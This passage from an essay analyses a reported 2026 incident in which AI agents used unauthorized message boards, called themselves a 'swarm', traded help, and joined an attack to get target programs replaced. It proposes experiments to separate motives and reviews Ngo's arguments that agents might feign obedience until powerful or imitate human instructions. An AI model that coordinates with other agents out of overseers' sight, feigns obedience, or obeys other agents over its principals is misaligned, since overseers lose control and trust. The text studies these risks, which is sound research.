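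A third possibility, suggested by a commenter on *When models identify as a swarm*, a 2026 essay on the incident, is that agents helped because they expected help in return. Wijk and colleagues found a few explicit trades. In one, an agent offered to help run a process meant to get another agent's target program replaced if the other agent did the same for it. Such trades were rare, and an agent that helps just before its run ends cannot expect repayment, though it may be returning earlier help. The classification of motives cannot settle this because it counts altruism and reciprocity together.

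The agents may also have been repeating a routine that worked in one training environment. According to OpenAI's account, agents had used unauthorized message boards during training since May 2026. If finding a board and joining its busiest project had often led to reward, training could have reinforced those steps without making the agents care about the group. This explanation fits how quickly more than 90 percent of the agents already active on the board joined the attack, often without much deliberation. It fits less well with the agents that carefully weighed the benefits to others against the risks to themselves.

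These explanations can all be partly true, and different agents may have acted for different reasons.

### Calling the group a swarm

Some agents called the group a "swarm" in their messages and reasoning. The essay suggests that agents that see themselves as members of a swarm may act more like members of one, based on research into how language models' descriptions of themselves affect their behavior. Because agents read each other's messages, the label could spread, and each agent that adopted it would write more messages that encouraged others to adopt it.

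The essay presents this as a hypothesis and notes that other agents used more neutral terms. The label "swarm" may also result from cooperation rather than cause it, since an agent that finds hundreds of others already working together might describe what it sees. Researchers could test this by replaying conversations from the same point with "swarm" replaced by "other agents", then comparing how often the next agent takes a risk for the group.

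A commenter on *The artificial self*, an essay on AI identity, argues that copies coordinate well mainly when developers design and prompt them to work on the same task. The incident is a partial counterexample, because OpenAI had not asked these agents to work together. But their tasks were similar and most faced the same obstacle, so the incident is not evidence that copies would cooperate when their users had conflicting interests.

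### How to separate the explanations

Experimenters could offer agents choices in which the explanations lead to different behavior. The table shows what each one predicts.

| If the agent ... | Group would gain, nobody asks | Coordinator asks, group would lose | Group would gain, nobody can repay the help |
|---|---|---|---|
| values the group's result | Helps | Refuses | Helps |
| follows the coordinator | Does not help | Complies | Helps only if told to |
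| expects help in return | Helps if others can repay it | Complies if others can repay it | Does not help |

A learned routine could produce any of these patterns in a familiar setting. To detect such a routine, researchers would have to change the type of task and how the agents communicate while keeping the gains and losses the same.

The training would also need controls. Researchers could train copies of one model on the same tasks, some with individual rewards and others with the group's total. A further set could train as subagents that are rewarded for following a coordinator. Each condition would need several training runs. In the tests, every agent would have its own score and know that no other agent shared it. Researchers could then estimate w for each kind of training by varying p and G. If training on the group's total raised w in new environments, but the other kinds did not,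 that would be direct evidence for the reward-sacrifice hypothesis.

A test of sacrifice could start from Malenfant and Richards's hidden-gifts task, because the agent that benefits from the key cannot see who left it. The test would also have to leave an agent worse off for giving up the key, for example by taking away part of its individual reward.

### Ngo's argument about collective AI

In 2020, before any of these systems existed, Richard Ngo considered what goals agents might develop when they train together. His essays *Multi-agent safety* and *AGIs as collectives* are about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad, human-like abilities.

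Ngo expects the most interesting behavior of agents trained in groups to come from their interactions, and only indirectly from the reward. If agents compete for virtual food, for example, they may learn to communicate, form coalitions and gather resources. Because these habits are useful in almost any situation, long training could turn them into lasting motivations that a short period of later training might not remove. An agent that already wants resources when it is trained to run a company could learn to pretend to be obedient until it has more power.

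He therefore proposes teaching agents to obey during the long early phase. Humans would give instructions inside the training environment, and agents would receive large rewards for following them and large penalties for ignoring them. The instructions should often conflict with what the agents already want, so that obedience is the only reliable way to earn the rewards.

One commenter objected that agents could learn to obey only as a means to survival or resources, which is the same problem as with the company director. Ngo agreed that this was a concern but hoped that starting the new training early, say 20 percent of the way through rather than 99 percent, would make a large difference. Trainers could also choose instructions that oppose the agents' existing motivations, which is harder when the task is to run a company.

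Another commenter pointed out that agents might exploit each other's obedience by imitating the human voice. Training would then favor agents that distrust any instruction that isn't in exactly the expected form. In the July 2026 incident, agents accepted assignments from other agents, which makes the risk more concrete. Ngo's proposal requires instructions that clearly come from humans, so agents would have to learn whom to obey as well as how to obey.

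In *AGIs as collectives*, Ngo thinks that a large group of generally intelligent agents, considered as one system, would probably be less goal-directed than a single AGI of equal ability. Its members may want different things, although competition between them could push the group toward dangerous behavior. Donald Hobson replied that the line between one AI and many is often unclear, and suggested cutting all connections between two parts of a system and checking whether each part still pursues goals. Ngo told Wei Dai that reducing goal-directedness should help, all else equal, because extreme goal-directedness is an important part of the main argument for risk. Wei Dai disagreed because he expects most kinds of AGI to be unsafe, including those that are not highly goal-directed. Ngo replied that most arguments for those other dangers had not yet received enough scrutiny to deserve much confidence.

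Ngo's argument depends on an assumption about how each member is rewarded. He defines a collective AGI as one whose members are not trained centrally on a single objective, and he expects them to cooperate because cooperation serves their individual incentives. A team with a shared reward does not fit this definition. It also differs from the single AGI that he contrasts with the collective, because its members still act separately.

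A shared reward gives all members the same incentives during training, which removes one reason to expect their goals to differ. They may still learn different goals, as the landmark agents did when they learned to prefer particular landmarks.

The obedience proposal also works best if each agent is rewarded for its own conduct. If 100 agents receive only the total number of instructions the group followed, each would need far more experience to learn that its own disobedience reduced the reward. Ngo cites Sunehag and colleagues' work on lazy agents to explain why it may be hard to retrain a collective whose members trained individually. Methods such as C3 can help, but they became less reliable as teams grew, and a collective could have thousands of members.
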